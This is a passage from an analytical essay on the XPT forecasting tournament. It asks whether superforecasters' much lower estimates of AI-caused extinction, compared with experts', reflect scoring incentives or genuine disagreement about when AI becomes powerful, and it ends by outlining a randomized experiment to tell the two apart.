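Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030.

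Superforecasters had more reason to be honest here than on extinction. Under the Brier score, someone who believed 24.6% but reported 9.7% would worsen their expected score by about 0.022, roughly 32 times the penalty for believing 3% and reporting 0.38%. So superforecasters probably gave low numbers because they believed AI would advance slowly. Someone who believes that should also give a lower chance of extinction from AI by 2100, with or without a prize.

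A factor of 2.5 is still well short of eight, but extinction from AI requires several things to happen, and disagreements about each multiply. If two people differ by a factor of 2.5 on the probability that dangerous AI arrives in time, and by a factor of 3.2 in the same direction on the probability that it would then kill everyone, their overall estimates differ by a factor of eight.

After the tournament, XPT participants answered a survey that gives some idea of how much depends on the arrival of powerful AI. Hadshar and the institute report answers from 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts. "AGI" here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. "Transformative AI" means a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%.

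| Extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100, from AI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Nobody could collect a prize for a correct "yes" in any row, yet the ratio between the two groups' forecasts falls from nine to less than two. A disagreement about how soon AI becomes powerful and dangerous can explain that fall, but the missing reward can't, because it is the same in every row.

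The table's comparison is rough because the follow-up questions about AGI asked for the chance of human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and the gap on extinction from all causes was already only sixfold. The drop from ninefold to sixfold may therefore come from the wording. The answers for 2200 are harder to explain this way.

### What overall accuracy adds

Across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

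Superforecasters made up for their errors on AI partly by doing better on climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

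Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both hydrogen and AI. Their forecasts were more accurate for hydrogen, but experts did better on AI. The same tendency would lower a forecast of extinction, and it has little to do with whether anyone could collect a prize in 2100. Earlier rewards may partly explain it, though. On the resolved XPT questions, a simple rule predicting no change beat individual forecasters. If earlier tournaments had many such questions, they would have tended to give the title of superforecaster to people who expect little change.

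The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. If a strong interest in scores made people both work hard on checkable questions and understate extinction risk, the most accurate forecasters should have given the lowest extinction figures. The absence of this pattern is weak evidence against understatement, because with only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events or slow trends, luck could hide a modest relationship.

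More recent results also suggest that the groups sincerely disagree about the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

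Experts also made some very large errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

People who expect very rapid progress have erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July 2026 update raised the estimate to about 75%.

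These results favour the experts' view of how fast AI would improve. They are much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would kill everyone, which is a separate part of the disagreement.

### Disasters that leave someone to pay

If superforecasters understate the risk of extinction because nobody can collect a reward afterwards, the gap between them and the experts should be wider for extinction than for a catastrophe with billions of survivors. It is wider for AI by 2100, where the experts' median is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction and 5.6 times for catastrophe. It is also wider for all causes together, where the ratios are 6 and 2.2.

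But for AI, the difference is too small to account for much of the gap. If the whole difference came from superforecasters shading their extinction forecasts, their unshaded forecast would have been about 0.53% instead of 0.38%, and the experts' forecast would still have been 5.6 times as high.

The catastrophe forecast also limits how much shading there could have been. Almost any extinction caused by AI would count as a catastrophe too, so a person who gives catastrophe a 2.13% chance can't consistently give extinction much more than that. Even if superforecasters secretly thought that every AI catastrophe would kill everyone, their honest extinction forecast would be about 2.13%, which is still below the experts' 3%. (A slow extinction, in which fewer than 10% of people died in any five-year period, would be an exception. The group medians also needn't obey this limit exactly, although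 each consistent individual's forecasts must.)

Across all causes, the ratio of experts' forecasts to superforecasters' drops more, from 6 for extinction to 2.2 for catastrophe, but much of that drop may come from the mix of risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Their overall catastrophe forecast therefore depends heavily on nuclear war, while AI matters more to their extinction forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts also gave higher extinction forecasts than superforecasters for nuclear and biological risks, but that the difference was much larger for AI.

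We should also expect a wider gap on extinction because killing everyone is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity. Hadshar and the institute list this among the main arguments XPT teams gave for low forecasts. The logistics would be extremely challenging, and an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. A sceptic convinced by this will lower the extinction forecast more than the catastrophe forecast, even without considering prizes.

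Comparing different causes helps to separate the two explanations. The table uses the superforecasters' medians for 2100 from Hadshar and the institute. (The figures for pathogens come from the survey after the tournament.)

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
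| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

Extinction would cancel every prize regardless of its cause, so the missing payment should lower all the extinction forecasts by about the same proportion. But the shares in the last column differ by a factor of about 100. Their order makes sense, because a natural disease is likely to miss some isolated people, while a hostile AI could go looking for them. Superforecasters evidently thought about how each disaster would unfold. They could still have cut every answer by the same factor afterward, but extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe, so their catastrophe forecast for AI limits how large that cut could have been. The AI experts' share was 25%, not far above the superforecasters' 18%, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause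 a catastrophe.

The difference between the two kinds of event was much larger in the institute's follow-up project on AI, run in April and May 2023. One question covered "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. The medians were 32% and 1%, a ratio of about 32, on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

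The lack of a payment after extinction would explain that fivefold drop in the ratio, but so would the way the organisers recruited people. They chose sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and worried participants whom they expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. People picked for extreme answers to one question usually give less extreme answers to another. The groups also still differed by a factor of 32 on the question that would leave about three billion survivors to score and pay forecasters.

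### Near and distant deadlines

Any temptation to shade forecasts should be strongest for 2030, because the prize would come soonest and apparently depended on accuracy. If superforecasters responded more strongly to that temptation than experts did, the gap between the two groups should be widest for 2030.

| Deadline | Extinction from AI: superforecasters and experts | Ratio | Catastrophe from AI: superforecasters and experts | Ratio |
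| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.0001% and 0.02% | 200 | 0.01% and 0.35% | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.03% and 1.1% | 37 | 0.73% and 5% | 7 |
| 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | 8 | 2.13% and 12% | 6 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction risk is widest for 2030, but so is their gap on catastrophe risk, where survivors could still collect rewards for accurate forecasts. Anything that widens both gaps therefore can't depend on no one surviving to be rewarded.

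Scoring gives forecasters little incentive to be honest about probabilities as low as those for catastrophe by 2030. A forecaster who believed 0.35% and reported 0.01% would expect to lose about one cent on a $1,000 Brier stake. The 35-fold gap on that question is therefore not proof that people disagree this much even when honesty is rewarded. The questions about AI benchmarks are a better test of honest disagreement because misreporting on them carried a larger expected loss.

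Different beliefs about timing explain the pattern more easily than incentives do. Suppose experts expect AI capable of killing everyone around 2060 and superforecasters expect it around 2085, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 20 years. Suppose also that experts think such an AI is six times as likely to cause extinction. If any extinction soon follows the AI's arrival, the experts' probability of extinction is about 134 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 46 times for 2050 and 7.6 times for 2100. The dates are invented, but the example comes close to the real pattern without assuming that anyone responds to incentives.

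Early in a forecast period, a 25-year delay in the technology's arrival makes an outcome "almost impossible" rather than "unlikely". Both superforecasters and experts think the technology will probably have arrived by 2100, so most of the remaining gap comes from their different views of what it would do.

The groups do disagree about timing. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave it 9%. In the later project, participants estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

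### The same disagreement without the same rewards

If the tournament's reward scheme created the gap, the gap should be different in studies that paid people differently or didn't pay them for accuracy. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT experts' overall extinction forecasts were roughly in line with earlier academic work, which had simply asked experts what they thought. The experts' high figures therefore don't seem to depend on the XPT's prizes, but there was no earlier work on superforecasters to compare with.

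The gap between superforecasters and AI experts was widest before the teams had discussed anything, so it did not develop through months of trying to impress teammates. In the private forecasts at the start of the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and AI experts put it at 6%, a ratio of 12. By the end, the ratio was about eight. Karger was reluctant to read much into the change because news about AI may have influenced people, and more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Participants must have brought any influence from colleagues or past contests into the tournament with them.

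The 2023 project put far more effort into discussion. Moderators ran about 35 video calls between people on opposite sides, and participants had to summarise each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

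Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap can't show whether a reward caused it. The project is more useful for showing how answers changed with the question. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. The worried group gave a median of 40%, and the sceptics 30%.

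No forecaster will live to see those answers scored, yet the sceptics gave a figure of 30%, compared with their initial forecast of 0.1% for existential catastrophe by 2100. If they gave low numbers whenever nobody could check them, this figure should have been low too.

This doesn't rule out a narrower effect that applies only when everyone dies, because many of the bad outcomes in the 1,000-year question would leave survivors. Reputation could also matter less over such a long period, since a sceptic who gives 30% within 1,000 years sounds less alarmist than one who gives 30% by 2100. But the simplest reading is that sceptics take the danger seriously and expect it later. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over 1,000 years would reach about 2.7% by 2100, close to the 1% they gave for AI killing more than 60% of humanity.

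One finding from the project gives more support to social influence. The worried group considered what would happen if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2030. In that case, its median forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. A forecaster who wanted to keep agreeing with respected colleagues would respond this way, but so would one who thought those colleagues must have learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second motive is more likely, though they haven't yet separated the two.

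Superforecasters' spending choices offer another check on whether they were more worried about AI than their forecasts implied. When a survey after the tournament asked them to divide $50 billion among efforts to reduce different risks, as if nobody were yet spending anything, they gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. That order matches their catastrophe forecasts of 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. In XPT surveys about how to divide an extra $10,000, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, but superforecasters seem to have done so because they thought work on AI risk was short of money.

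### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of incentives, because changing the question also changes people's beliefs about the answer. A better test would ask everyone the same question and randomly assign the reward scheme. The 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring did this with three reward schemes, but its participants came from the general public and its questions resolved within a month. Nobody appears to have run such a test with superforecasters and AI specialists on questions about extinction.

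Such an experiment could first ask everyone for unpaid, private forecasts of three events by 2035: extinction from AI, an AI catastrophe that leaves most people alive, and an AI milestone that the organisers can check sooner. The organisers would then randomly assign members of each group to a flat fee, reciprocal scoring or bets that pay the forecaster in advance. After some time for research, everyone would forecast again. People under reciprocal scoring would give only one answer to each question, because the experiment needs to test the conflict between stating their own belief and making the prediction they expect to pay best. The XPT removed that conflict by letting forecasters state their own belief separately from their paid prediction.

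For the bets, each forecaster would state a probability and the organisers would draw the terms at random. If the terms were attractive at that probability, the forecaster would receive money immediately and owe a larger sum in 2035 unless the event had happened. Forecasters would miss good bets if they stated too low a probability and accept bad ones if they stated too high a one.

The organisers could strengthen the incentive to report small probabilities accurately by drawing only terms that break even at probabilities between 0% and 5%. With a repayment of $1,000, someone who believed the probability was 3% but stated 0.38% would then expect to lose about $6.90, before discounting. If the break-even probabilities ranged from 0% to 100%, the expected loss would be only 34 cents.

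Some people would overstate the risk of extinction just to get a cheap loan. A person who wants cash now has much the same reason to overstate the risk of catastrophe, so a change that appears only in the extinction forecasts would be harder to explain by a need for money.

If superforecasters understate extinction risk because nobody can penalise them for it, those who bet should raise their extinction forecasts more than those paid a flat fee, without a similar increase in their catastrophe forecasts. If experts exaggerate the risk because they face no penalty for it, those who bet should lower their forecasts. If both groups say what they believe, the gap between them should be about the same under bets as under a flat fee. Even then, reciprocal scoring might narrow the gap by leading people to report what they expect the other group to say.

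The main obstacle is the number of people required. Suppose forecasts vary so widely that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a reward cuts the gap from eightfold to fourfold, the organisers would need about 350 people from each group under each scheme. Using the first round of forecasts as a baseline would reduce that to about 70 if people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.9. With three schemes, the experiment would still need about 210 AI specialists, seven times as many as answered the XPT's AI questions.
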